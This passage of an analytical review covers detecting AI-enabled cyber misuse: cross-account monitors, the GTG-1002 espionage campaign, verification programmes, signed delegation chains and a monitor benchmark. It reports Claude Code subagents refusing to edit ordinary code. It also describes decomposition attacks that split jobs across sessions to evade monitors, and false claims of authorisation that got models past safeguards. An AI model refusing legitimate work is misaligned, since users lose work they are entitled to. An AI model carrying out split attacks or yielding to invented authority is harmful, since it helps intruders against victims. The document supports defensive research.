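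Larger clusters make the problem worse under a rule that adds up the highest scores. Suppose that 2% of the requests from a harmless server-maintenance template score 0.5 or more. With the invented settings above, two such requests send a cluster to review. The chance of containing at least two is about 0.4% for a cluster of five requests and over 99.9% for a cluster of 500. Removing exact duplicates would help little, because most of the requests would differ in a file name or an address. A popular template would keep reaching the cross-context monitor, and its users would depend on that model's judgment.

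Brown and colleagues tell the model to treat repeated offensive steps in different sessions as strong evidence of systematic misuse, but not to refuse merely because a request mentions vulnerabilities or capture-the-flag exercises. They acknowledge in the same instructions that their policy is deliberately conservative and can block legitimate defensive work.

A security class is the hardest case for the experiment. Capture-the-flag exercises are common homework, and thirty students doing the same one on the same evening would send similar, somewhat suspicious requests from thirty accounts. The experiment counts these exercises as harmful. Brown and colleagues say they chose this policy for testing, and they do not claim that a provider should refuse such tasks. Still, a monitor tuned to their labels would be correct, by those labels, to stop the class.

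The experiment's benign traffic included recorded runs from one benchmark, which probably share much of their wording, so the low false-positive rates suggest that similarity alone rarely leads to a refusal. But those runs fixed ordinary bugs, which gets a low suspicion score. The experiment had no control group of accounts that were both similar and mildly suspicious, such as those of a firm testing its own servers, users of a security template, or students in a class.

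*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem more directly, with a monitor that compares requests from all users without any account information. One component learns to place pieces of the same harmful job close together, even when they share little wording. This can also group requests from innocent people interested in the same subject, so a second component checks that requests are similar in ordinary meaning before suspicion passes from one to another. The test data included benign jobs split by the same models as the malicious ones, so the monitor could not succeed just by recognising the style of a splitting program. It caught more than 76% of malicious jobs with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. However, the benign jobs came from general collections of instructions and the malicious ones from lists of harmful requests, so their subjects still differed.

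*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, which shares its lead author with *TwinGate*, removed that difference. Its researchers collected 11,393 benign requests for the same pieces of functionality that attackers needed. They adapted both monitors to read this traffic and allowed them to refuse at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of ordinary ones. Within those limits, neither monitor stopped any attacks. The version based on Brown and colleagues' design recognised the relevant functionality well, with an AUC of 0.97 against ordinary traffic. Its AUC for separating attack requests from benign requests for the same functionality was initially 0.998, but all the benign requests started with the same leftover template text. After the researchers deleted that text, the AUC was 0.50.

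This test was unusually hard because the adapted monitors read only requests, without the agents' tool activity, and the requests were designed so that nothing in their text showed whose answers would be combined. A careless attacker would leave more evidence. Still, the result shows that similarity within a cluster is evidence that several people are asking for the same kind of help, but doesn't establish whether one person is collecting all the answers. To find that out, a provider needs information about the accounts, such as payment details or verified identities, and asking for it reduces users' privacy and excludes some of them.

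### What comparison costs in privacy

A monitor that compares accounts has to keep conversations and use them to judge other people. In Brown and colleagues' design, the cross-context monitor reads excerpts from several accounts to decide on one request. A law firm's conversation could therefore be used as evidence for refusing a stranger's request. The stranger could hardly contest the refusal, because the provider could not show them the excerpts from other accounts.

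Clio protects privacy in two ways, depending on its use. For research, it applies four protections: the model leaves private details out of each summary, the system drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations, the model leaves private details out of the cluster descriptions, and another model removes any descriptions that still contain private details. Anthropic promises on its Clio help page that, in this use, employees cannot read raw conversations and the tool never analyses a particular person's behaviour.

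When Anthropic uses Clio for safety investigations, it turns off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and can trace results back to accounts. This removes most of the protections that let Clio's research findings be published, because investigators need to identify the accounts behind a cluster. Tamkin and colleagues explain that enforcement requires this, and that only a small number of authorised staff can see the results. The analysis excludes some trusted organisations whose contracts forbid keeping their data.

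The research use has since grown. In August 2026, Anthropic renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and announced a pilot in which three outside groups designed studies of about 250,000 conversations each. The groups received only cluster descriptions and counts, and Anthropic passed clusters that showed rule-breaking to its enforcement team. Anthropic warns that the descriptions sometimes "assume the worst", because it designed the prompts to prioritise finding harm over avoiding false alarms. It also warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so an honest user could get a worse label on a second run despite having done nothing different.

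Researchers disagree about how well the research protections work. In two weeks, the Imperial College team could not identify any user from the published clusters. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio by adding conversations of their own, and recovered the medical history from up to 65% of a set of synthetic medical chats. Anthropic considers such an attack possible on the real system but far too difficult for the reward, because the attacker's conversations would have to be picked in random sampling from a huge volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit never tested an adversary who can add conversations, so the protection depends mainly on the attack being difficult.

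Other researchers want a privacy guarantee that does not depend on guessing what an attacker would find worthwhile. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025) built *Urania*, a system for Google that clusters conversations under differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any single record can change the published result. *SHIP* (2026), which proposes a newer method of this kind, calls Urania a differentially private version of Clio. Google used Urania on real prompts in a 2026 study of how people generate and edit images.

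These methods suit the study of broad habits but are bad at catching a distributed attack, because the limit that hides one patient's conversation also largely hides six conversations by an intruder.

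## The view that the manner of orchestration gives misuse away

A defender can examine how much a workflow does without a person, how it moves from one step to the next, and which steps it includes, rather than comparing accounts. Drawing on Anthropic's investigations, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) argue in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* that these features identify the most dangerous attackers better than technical skill, the number of attack techniques or the product used to reach the model. They say the highest-risk accounts currently stand out because their users ask for hands-on work inside a network they have already broken into. They expect such requests to become common, and the highest-risk accounts to stand out instead by their scaffolding, the code and tools around a model that let it carry an attack from stage to stage by itself.

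The evidence about scaffolding comes mainly from one case, the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025.

### The espionage campaign

Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

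A human operator started each attack by entering a target. The group's framework used Claude to divide the attack into technical tasks for subagents, such as scanning for weaknesses, testing credentials, extracting data and moving to other machines. Each task looked legitimate by itself, and the operators misled Claude about the purpose of the work. The framework tracked progress, decided when to start the next phase and combined results from many sessions.

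Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People approved the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to reach more systems, and the final choice of data to take. In one database theft, Claude worked for 2 to 6 hours, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take.

The estimate is based on the pace and volume of the requests. At the peak, the group sent thousands of requests, sustaining several operations per second. Claude also read far more data than it wrote, which Anthropic takes as a sign that it was analysing stolen material rather than explaining things to a person. This is good evidence that a machine was running the operation but weaker evidence of malice, since a company that had Claude read its own server logs could produce the same pattern.

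Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. Investigators then spent ten days mapping the operation and banned accounts as they identified them, but Anthropic does not explain how they matched one account to another. Claude had kept structured notes on the services it found, the credentials it collected and the progress of each attack, so that a different operator could take over. Such notes could also help an investigator connect sessions, although Anthropic does not say whether they did.

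The campaign was structured much like a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses. The group relied mostly on standard open-source testing tools. Professional testers may also need approval before they go from scanning to exploitation, and a testing firm may work for several clients at once, though it would have permission from each of them.

### Ranking 832 banned accounts

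Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, summarised what each had done, and matched the actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue groups techniques under 14 tactics, or aims, such as stealing credentials or avoiding detection. Across the accounts, they recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

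Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts:

risk = threat (0–35) + vulnerability (0–35) + impact (0–30).

Guru and colleagues base the threat part on the clarity of the person's intent, their technical skill, outside intelligence about them and their attempts to avoid detection. The vulnerability part covers how far the model could enable the harm, and interfaces that can automate actions get the most points. The impact part covers actual or potential consequences.

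Security teams traditionally multiply such factors, so a zero in any one makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, to keep partial cases visible. In one of their examples, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces working attack code. With invented scores of 0 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 15 for impact, multiplication gives 0 and addition gives 45. Addition is a sensible way to decide what to investigate, but a high score does not show that someone meant harm, because 45 is close to the average score of the banned accounts.

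| Feature of the account | Relation to the risk score |
|---|---|
| Number of techniques (median 16) | Weak correlation, r = 0.27 |
| Technical skill | Weak correlation with the rest of the score, r = 0.28 |
| Interface (80% misused Claude Code) | No statistically detectable difference |
| Lateral movement (54 accounts) | Mean score 56.4, against 46.8 for all accounts |

A correlation of 0.27 means the number of techniques accounts for only about 7% of the variation in scores (0.27² ≈ 0.07). Lateral movement, moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network, was the strongest marker. Several other techniques used after a break-in, including the theft of stored credentials, were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as in the whole group. Preparatory work, such as writing malicious code, was common at every level of risk.

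GTG-1002 used 30 techniques and received the maximum risk score of 100. Dozens of medium-risk accounts used a comparable number, and several low-risk accounts used more. Guru and colleagues therefore attribute GTG-1002's rank to orchestration: Claude ran commands itself, chose what to probe next, and used credentials from one system to get into another.

The lateral-movement result may be partly circular. Guru and colleagues give lateral movement and similar techniques the highest risk weight in their scoring, so accounts that used them would tend to score higher anyway. They checked whether technical skill caused the same problem by removing it from the score, and the ranking barely changed. They report no such check for lateral movement.

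A rule based on lateral movement would also miss most of the accounts that a defender cares about. About 33% of accounts were at medium risk or above in the first half of the year and 56% in the second, so at least roughly 275 of the 832 were in that range. Even if those included all 54 accounts that used lateral movement, the rule would find less than a fifth of the accounts at medium risk or above.

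The claim about orchestration has weaker support, because the study did not measure orchestration across the accounts. Guru and colleagues point out that ATT&CK has no category for an AI that runs a whole attack or changes course by itself, and they call for new ones. GTG-1002 also had a state sponsor and confirmed government victims, both of which could have raised its score. One case can't show how much of its score of 100 came from how the group organised its agents.

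### What connected the pieces in other cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes what connected the pieces of several operations, often infrastructure or timing. One commercial influence operation ran about 70 fake news websites that looked like independent local newsrooms. Anthropic saw signs of coordination when the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. All the sites shared one deployment, which let investigators trace them to one operator's account. In a Chinese operation that monitored dissidents, shared infrastructure led investigators from one group of accounts to a second.

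The best example of evidence from orchestration is an influence operation aligned with an Iranian opposition group. The operation's members shared no account infrastructure and showed no coordination, but they used the same agent platform, and investigators found the same operating playbook in every workspace. Honest teams share templates too, so the playbook alone would have been weak evidence. Anthropic also established that at least four members worked for the group's official media outlets.

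Shared infrastructure can mislead too. One account was used to draft a grant application for dual-use virus research, and Anthropic traced its logins to proxies shared with a network of accounts the company had already banned. The account turned out to belong to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. A monitor that treated everything behind the account as one workflow would have combined the virus research with other customers' work.

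Anthropic uses account metadata and signs of irregular activity to find networks of fraudulent accounts that copy Claude's abilities into other models. It tries to attribute each network to an organisation instead of banning the accounts one by one. This kind of evidence can be strong, but it concerns who is behind the accounts, and its usefulness doesn't depend on whether an agent split a task.

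### No innocent accounts in the sample

The main objection to the 832-account study is that Anthropic had banned every account in it. The study can rank malicious users against one another, but it can't show how often honest users display the same signals. How much a signal should change a defender's mind depends on the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(signal | malicious) ÷ P(signal | benign).

The study estimates that 6.5% of malicious accounts (54 of 832) used Claude for lateral movement, but it gives no estimate for benign accounts. The ratio of the two shares would be 65, which is strong evidence of misuse, if 0.1% of benign accounts did so, but it would be 1, which is useless as evidence, if 6.5% did. Among firms that test networks for a living, the share could well be above 6.5%, and within that group lateral movement would be slight evidence of innocence.

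Even the 6.5% is uncertain as an estimate for all attackers. Anthropic found the accounts through its automated safeguards and its own investigators, so the sample leans towards behaviour they already look for. It leaves out attackers who avoided detection or left too little detail to analyse. A better test would use matched pairs.

### Honest agents that trigger intruder alarms

Some evidence about benign agent activity comes from security companies. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* covers a week of alerts in June 2026 from software that monitors customers' Windows machines for suspicious behaviour. Many of the software's rules target human intruders and predate the widespread use of coding agents. Claude Code, Codex and similar tools now trigger these rules during ordinary work.

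Of the alerts that blocked an agent's action, 56.2% (counted per machine) concerned access to credentials. In a typical case, a popular add-on decrypted data saved in a web browser so that Claude Code could control the browser. Some malware steals passwords the same way. Sophos considers that case almost certainly benign but thinks the alert was justified.

Other rules record an action without blocking it. Evasion was the largest category among these, at 38.5%. It was also the most widespread tactic in Anthropic's study, where 84.4% of the banned accounts used it. The two percentages measure different things and can't be compared directly, but they show that a damning-sounding category also covers the side effects of normal programming.

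In another case, Codex tried to download Python from its official website using a built-in Windows tool that intruders also favour, and Sophos' software blocked it. After several more attempts over about ten minutes, the agent switched to a second tool that intruders also use, and the software blocked that too. Sophos observes that changing approach after a failure used to distinguish a live intruder from a simple script, but that benign agents now do it routinely. This complicates Anthropic's plans, because Guru and colleagues list AI-directed changes of course among the new signals that Anthropic is developing.

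Findings from other security companies also suggest that legitimate and malicious agent activity can look alike. Elastic describes several days of activity in which a coding agent appeared to have made a private administration page reachable from the internet. The records were consistent with someone using an agent to manage their own dashboard, but Elastic still recommends treating such an alert as severe. The Hacker News (2026) points out that benign agents, agents run by attackers and hijacked agents now produce the same kinds of events. It also reports that 82% of the intrusions detected by the security company CrowdStrike in 2025 involved no malware. Defenders had turned to looking for suspicious behaviour because attackers were using valid passwords and trusted tools, but legitimate agents now routinely behave in the same ways.

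Sophos' figures are shares of alerts, so they don't measure what fraction of honest agents trigger one. Sophos calls the data a first pass and says the shift is not yet large. Its software records the programs that run on a computer, while the AI model's provider may also see that the user asked to install Python. That context could remove some of the ambiguity.

*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a paper on finding AI agents that employees run without approval, includes a test of "behavioural twins". An AI agent and an ordinary program ran the same script in the same way, with the same pattern of network connections, and differed only in the remote service they contacted. Rules based on behaviour had to flag both or neither, while a detector that also identified the remote service flagged only the agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* concludes that whether a tool is authorised depends on identity and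 policy, which behaviour does not reveal.

### Signals that lose their value

In the second half of Guru and colleagues' study, more accounts asked for help with live operations, including some run by people with little skill. If this continues, they write, the techniques that now distinguish the riskiest attackers will become the baseline, and they expect orchestration to distinguish those attackers instead. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk.

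Orchestration may not remain a useful sign of misuse for long. Three months later, Anthropic reported that the operating model of the 2025 campaign had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. Public frameworks reproduce much of the scaffolding, and honest users already get similar scaffolding by default. Even if orchestration once distinguished an early attacker, it can't separate attackers from honest users when most of both groups use it.

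### Which signals survive

A structural signal is useful to the extent that people doing honest work have little reason to produce it. The five signals that investigators mention most often differ a good deal by that standard.

| Signal | Where honest workflows show it | What is left for a defender |
|---|---|---|
| Fan-out, or the use of many subagents | Some coding tools delegate by default | Almost nothing |
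| Autonomy | Agents start most of the model calls in ordinary coding sessions | Almost nothing |
| Speed | Companies also run automated jobs faster than a person could | A reason to look more closely at an account |
| Tool chaining | Coding agents try one tool after another until something works | Little, unless the order and the targets are also suspicious |
| Late-stage techniques | Security testers and some system administrators need them | Useful evidence against most users, but not against security professionals |

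Anthropic treats autonomy and harm as separate questions because a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins in its September report. A monitor that looked for autonomous agents would miss those attackers while flagging a great many programmers doing legitimate work.

Speed is a slightly better sign of misuse. Coding agents usually run little work in parallel, so several operations per second over a long period would be unusual for an individual, though normal for a company that processes documents in bulk. A provider can use speed to help decide which accounts to examine, as long as it compares each account with similar customers and doesn't treat a high rate as proof.

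Structure is more informative when the defender knows what a particular workflow normally looks like. *Skynet* (2026) proposes a monitor that learns the usual structure and meaning of a company's agent workflows from benign runs, then flags departures from them. The monitor needs no examples of attacks, but it does need a representative collection of benign runs, which a company that processes the same kind of invoice every day can supply far more easily than a provider with millions of different customers. A departure can also be innocent, for example when an employee gives the agents a new kind of job. The method is meant for attackers who interfere with a company's legitimate agents, and an intruder who builds a new orchestrator has no established routine to depart from.

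Late-stage techniques are the best evidence of misuse, because few ordinary tasks require someone to collect credentials on one machine and use them to enter another. The category needs to be narrow, since Sophos' alerts show that coding agents read stored credentials too often for that to be good evidence, and administrators routinely log in to remote machines with credentials they are supposed to have. Using newly found credentials to get into further systems is more unusual, though that judgment is based on what the tasks require, because nobody has published how often honest users do it.

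This signal can separate misuse from only some legitimate work. In the server example, it could distinguish the intruder from a programmer fixing a website, but not from the security team, which might also use working credentials to enter other machines in a full test. Guru and colleagues acknowledge the overlap, noting that Anthropic now sends higher-risk dual-use work through a verification programme for security professionals.

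## The view that purpose and authority must be verified

In the server example, only the security team has permission from the servers' owner. On this view, that permission is the evidence a defender needs. It exists outside the conversation, so someone has to supply it and the defender has to check it. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) takes this position, arguing that the risk of a dual-use capability depends on the user, the signs that the user is trustworthy and the level of access, as well as on the model.

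Authority is easier to verify than purpose because it usually leaves a record, such as a signed contract, of who may do what to whose system, and for how long. Purpose leaves no such record, so a provider may not be able to tell that an employee with permission to test servers plans to sell the results. In practice, a provider has to check authority and treat it as a stand-in for purpose, which works as long as most people with permission use it honestly.

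### When nobody checks

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from attackers' own files. In August 2026, Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, published a study of prompt logs and project files from attackers who used tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. The attackers had exposed the files online by mistake, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. The files covered malware development, criminal campaigns and the search for vulnerabilities.

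Cisco Talos found that models often helped users who claimed, without verification, to own the equipment or to be doing authorised testing. Splitting risky work across sessions and files also got models to help. The operators of one attack framework divided their campaigns among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full objective. The operators broke into a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia, and the researchers found little or no sign that the models had resisted.

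Other models asked for proof, such as a written scope for the test or a link to a bug bounty programme, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws. But their caution was inconsistent. In one operator's 64 sessions, a model asked for written authorisation before it would attack a live website, while in other sessions password attacks followed a short claim of ownership. Another model objected to a mass mailing to people who had never signed up, but dropped the objection when the operator claimed the recipients were former users, although the dataset names pointed to other companies.

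The researchers could not always tell who was honest either. The operator with 64 sessions had files that suggested real consultancy work, including a report attributed to a security company. The same operator later tested passwords on a shared server after acknowledging that the server did not belong to the target. Cisco Talos says it is difficult to know whether a person doing this kind of work has a client or has invented one to get past a model's safeguards. This strongly supports the view that purpose and authority must be verified, because the researchers had long records of the work and still could not tell whether the client was real.

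The study can't show how often false claims succeed, because it gives no total number of logs or success rate and covers only attackers careless enough to expose their files. Its findings also don't imply that models should refuse everyone who can't prove a claim. One set of files came from work on a real, private bug bounty programme and listed which machines were in scope, which were off limits and what the programme would pay for each class of flaw. The model cooperated, and the user, whom the researchers consider legitimate, collected more than 40 findings. Axios quotes Nick Biasini of Talos as saying that models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who do this work for a living.

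An unverified claim of purpose or authority is weak evidence because intruders can make it as easily as honest testers can. Verification helps only if it makes the claim much harder for intruders to support.

### Checking the customer

AI companies have started by verifying the people and organisations that use their models. Under terms updated in October 2026, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* offers approved security professionals fewer interruptions from the company's safeguards. Everyday work such as reviewing code and patching known flaws needs no approval. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. Both programmes have separate tiers for defensive work and offensive work, such as penetration testing.

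| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Verification Program, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws |
| Cyber Verification Program, Red Team Access | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing, development of attack tools |
| Cyber Verification Program, Specialized Access | Organisations, with up to 25 users | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
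| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Code review, malware analysis, incident response |
| Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, development of working attacks |

The checks get stricter as the work gets riskier. For Defense Access, an individual shows Anthropic a government photo ID, and an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access also needs evidence of its record, such as a professional accreditation or public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without such evidence can qualify if it has been registered for at least a year, has public information about its services, has at least two certified testers, and can show recent client work. Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications together with the US government. Some activities, including extortion and mass destruction of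 data, are forbidden in every tier.

OpenAI said in April 2026 that it was expanding its programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Access to the most capable models is narrower: *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber went first to a small number of approved customers. Google also gives vetted defenders a version of its Gemini 4 Argon model without cyber safeguards. The published terms of Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes don't include figures on how many approved customers later misuse their access, so it is hard to know how well the vetting works.

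These programmes verify the customer much more thoroughly than the individual job. Under Anthropic's terms, an in-house team applying for Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI limits Daybreak to systems that customers own, operate or have explicit permission to test. Neither company describes a routine check of each target. In the server example, an approved testing firm could map and test a stranger's servers by mistake, and the provider would have only the firm's general promise that it had permission.

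### Checking the target

An AI provider could ask for proof that the user controls the target. Organisations that issue security certificates for websites already do this by giving the applicant a random code to publish in the domain's settings or on the site, then checking that it appears there. The provider could use the same procedure to add a company's servers to a list of permitted targets, with an expiry date so that the permission doesn't outlast the company's control.

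Anthropic runs a related check for customers who use Claude through a cloud service. These customers run a command to show that they administer the cloud account they want to link. This is good evidence about who controls that account, but no evidence about who controls the servers the customer's agents will later test.

Control over a target and permission to test it can belong to different people. A testing firm doesn't control its client's domain, so the client would have to publish the code or sign a permission for the firm. An intruder who has taken over a web server could also publish a code on the site. A code in the domain's settings is better evidence, since breaking into one server doesn't usually give access to those settings. Shared servers are harder to verify because control over one website doesn't authorize anyone to attack the machine, which also hosts other people's sites.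 Internal servers may have no public address, so the provider would have to rely on a statement from the company that runs them.

### When the subagent doesn't know

Even if a provider has checked the customer and the target, the subagent doing the work may not know the result. In April 2026, missing context seemed to stop legitimate work for a Claude Code user, who had asked five subagents to reorganise code in an open-source project. Three of them refused to write any. *When Your Coding Agent Refuses to Edit Your Own Code* (Pico, 2026) describes the user's report, issue 49363 in the tool's public bug tracker.

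The tool attached a reminder to each file or search result that an agent read. The reminder was meant to stop Claude from improving malware, but one sentence, read literally, required the agent to refuse to improve any code. The main agent, which had more context, interpreted the sentence charitably, but the three subagents took it literally, and one wrote a detailed plan instead of the code. Anthropic had marked an earlier report of the same problem as fixed and closed it, but the new report came from a version that was 19 releases newer.

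Pico argues that better wording can't solve this, because a subagent can't reliably find out who started it or what the larger job is. Pico proposes giving each subagent a signed, short-lived token that names the user and the code repository and carries a trust score based on past behaviour. For a known user working on a known repository, the system could then leave out the general malware warning.

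The case is weaker evidence for tokens than Pico suggests. In a Hacker News post titled *Regression*, another user described agents that confirmed the code was not malware and still refused to edit it, so the wording of the reminder seems to have been at least part of the problem. Bolt, a platform for building software with AI, recorded a similar fault in which Claude Opus 4.7 commented on whether ordinary code was malicious and sometimes failed to finish. Bolt described it as a formatting issue and later marked it resolved. Pico was also writing for AgentLair, a company that builds such tokens. Still, the refusals show that a safeguard can block legitimate work when it treats missing context as a reason for suspicion.

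### Passing permission down the chain

A token that names the user and the repository would help with the coding case, but the server example needs more. The record that accompanies each subtask could contain five things:

D = (user, actions, targets, parent task, expiry).

The issuer signs the record with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether anyone has changed it since. When an agent hands part of its job to a subagent, it signs a new record and attaches the earlier ones. The new record may narrow the permission but never widen it:

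actionsₙ₊₁ ⊆ actionsₙ, targetsₙ₊₁ ⊆ targetsₙ, expiryₙ₊₁ ≤ expiryₙ.

Here n is the position in the chain, and ⊆ means "contains nothing beyond". A subagent with permission to scan 40 servers could let another subagent scan ten of them, but not any server outside the 40.

Suppose the head of security allows an employee to scan 40 of the company's servers and test stored logins on them until Friday. The employee's orchestrator finds 12 servers that accept logins and delegates the work as follows.

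| Who checks | Permission received | What it could check | What it would still take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Scan and test logins on 40 servers until Friday | The company's signature, the employee's identity and the date | What the employee plans to do with the results |
| Mapping subagent | Scan the 40 servers | Whether each address is on the list | That the company owns every server it listed |
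| Login subagent | Test logins on 12 servers | Whether the 12 are among the 40 and the action is allowed | That the logins came from the company's own store |
| Summary subagent | Read the findings, with no network access | Whether the findings came from the same parent task | That the findings are accurate |
| Provider | The signed records, without the full plan | The whole chain of signatures, and whether the company has proved control over the servers | What happens to the summary afterwards |

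These checks would be safer in ordinary software than in the models themselves. A model might misread a permission or accept a persuasive excuse, whereas the program that runs the tool calls can block a connection to any address that isn't on the approved list.

The intruder from the server example could also build a chain of validly signed records. But the provider could reject the chain because its first signer had never proved control over the servers. A signature proves who granted a permission, but the provider also needs separate evidence that the signer had the right to grant it. With that evidence, the provider could tell the security team from the intruder even if their traffic was otherwise identical.

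This also helps a provider that receives only one piece of a job. The provider of the model that checks logins would need only the permission for that subtask, not the full plan. An honest customer could use several providers and show each one a different part of the chain. The design depends on companies agreeing on a common format and on customers being willing to list their targets before the work starts.

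Current access programmes carry much less information. OpenAI lets approved customers label each API request with a Daybreak tier if the project has access. Beginning with GPT-6.1 Terra, an unlabelled request gets the standard safeguards even if the customer is approved. If an orchestrator doesn't label its subagents' requests, some could be refused in the middle of an approved job. The label gives the customer's level of access but doesn't identify the target or the parent task.

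### Stolen accounts, resellers and insiders

Verification can fail when someone other than the verified person uses an account. Axios reports that some attackers in the Talos study appeared to use compromised company accounts and API tokens. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, writes that the agency linked attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking frameworks, used with cheap open models or "illegal API resellers". Some of those frameworks began as tools for authorised testing.

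Providers have responded by making access harder to steal and share. Individuals need a physical security key to qualify for Daybreak, and for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also accepts requests only from approved network addresses. Anthropic requires API keys for Defense Access to expire within seven days, and will ban them from that tier from 15 December 2026. Both companies forbid customers to resell their special access. An approved firm needs separate permission from Anthropic to use Claude in client work, and under the usual arrangement the clients receive finished results and never prompt the model.

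These measures shorten how long a stolen credential is useful and make reselling it riskier, but they can't stop an attacker who controls an approved employee's computer. They have no effect on open models that attackers run themselves. When a model refused one attacker in the Cisco Talos study, the attacker switched to a model without safeguards and continued. Verification can protect a provider's strongest models, which is valuable while they are better than the alternatives, but it can't protect the target from every agent.

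An insider is a harder case, because the account, the device and the permission may all be genuine. Signed permissions would at least limit the damage. An employee with permission to test 40 servers until Friday couldn't have an agent test a different server or continue the following week. Anthropic requires organisations with Red Team Access to confirm that they run background checks, and it keeps data from most customers in the programme to help detect misuse. But an insider who stays within the permission and then sells the summary would pass every check in the table, so the company would need evidence of what happens to the data afterwards.

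### Honest users who can't prove it

Verification can't clear honest users who are unable to get verified. Suppose 1,000 accounts ask for help with dual-use work, and 100 of them are malicious. If 540 of the 900 honest accounts and two of the malicious ones pass the check, 360 honest accounts would remain unverified.

| | Verified | Not verified |
|---|---|---|
| **Malicious** | 2 | 98 |
| **Honest** | 540 | 360 |
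| **Share that is malicious** | 0.4% | 21% |

Passing the check is strong evidence of honesty here, but many honest users don't pass, so being unverified is only weak evidence of misuse. Blocking every unverified account would stop 98 attackers and 360 honest users. More thorough checks might stop the last two attackers, but could also leave more honest users unverified.

Current terms exclude some of these people. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff can't override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. The company also removed some individual users' access because of its own technical error and asked them to reapply, without guaranteeing approval. A self-employed penetration tester can't get Red Team Access from Anthropic as an individual, and a small firm without an accreditation or similar evidence must have two certified testers. People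 who need to remain anonymous, such as a researcher who fears retaliation for reporting a flaw, have no obvious way to join either programme.

The companies have partial answers. Anthropic lets independent researchers apply for Defense Access, aims to decide within two days and lets rejected applicants reapply after a week. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced in September 2026, commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. Money helps a small hospital more than it helps an anonymous researcher or someone in an excluded region. OpenAI also warns approved users that its safeguards may still block requests that look high-risk or too ambiguous.

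### Confidential work

The evidence that would clear an honest tester may be secret. A contract for a penetration test can reveal who the client is, which systems it is worried about and when the test will take place. A list of permitted targets would be useful to an intruder who stole it from the provider. Applicants for Anthropic's Specialized Access must also accept a review that involves the US government, and a power company outside the United States may not want that.

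Providers can reduce how much customers must reveal. Anthropic accepts redacted contracts and test reports from small firms. It normally requires data retention but exempts some organisations, and it plans to let eligible customers keep the data in cloud storage they control. A signed permission could go further by replacing the employee's name with a code that only the company can trace. The provider would still need to know which servers the agent may test, but it could check the permission without reading the contract or learning why the company ordered the test.

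## The view that actions should be judged, however the work was split

Most agents today work without a signed permission. On another view, a defender can still prevent harm by judging each consequential action, such as entering an account without permission or sending stolen data to a stranger, when an agent commits to it. This judgment does not depend on how many agents did the work or why the user divided it. Limits on what any agent can reach contain the damage when the judgment is wrong.

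Pramod and colleagues favour judging the agent's actions because a harmful instruction can reach the agent in more than one way. An attacker may type it in pieces as a user, or plant it in an email or web page through prompt injection. Either way, the harm happens only when the agent acts, so their benchmark, published in October 2026, scores the same monitors on both kinds of attack.

### When a transcript becomes harmful

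The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts of an agent working with a user and tools.

| Transcripts | Number | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| Split jobs, half of them harmful | 1,165 | Whether a monitor recognises decomposition attacks |
| Harmful split jobs with benign requests mixed in | 582 | Whether it still does when the harmful steps are further apart |
| Refusal twins | 1,644 | Whether it reacts to the request or to what the agent does |
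| Prompt injections, which the agent obeys in two thirds of cases | 2,828 | Whether it recognises another kind of attack |

The requests in the split jobs come from DecomposedHarm. The language model Gemma 4 wrote the agent's replies and made up the tools' outputs, so no real tool ran.

Earlier benchmarks mostly asked whether a monitor flagged a harmful transcript at all. Pramod and colleagues also ask whether the first flag fell inside the harm window mentioned earlier. Let E be the first message in which the agent commits to something concretely harmful, O the first in which it commits to the attacker's overall goal, and X the first tool call at or after O. The window runs from E to X. If a monitor first flags the transcript at message t*, then

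interval score = 1 if E ≤ t* ≤ X, and 0 otherwise.

The average over all harmful transcripts is the share that the monitor flags on time. For example, one version of the phishing job described earlier has 72 messages, numbered 0 to 71.

| Message | What the agent does | A first flag here is |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Drafts the email | Early |
| 25 | Commits to sending it to the company's staff (E) | On time |
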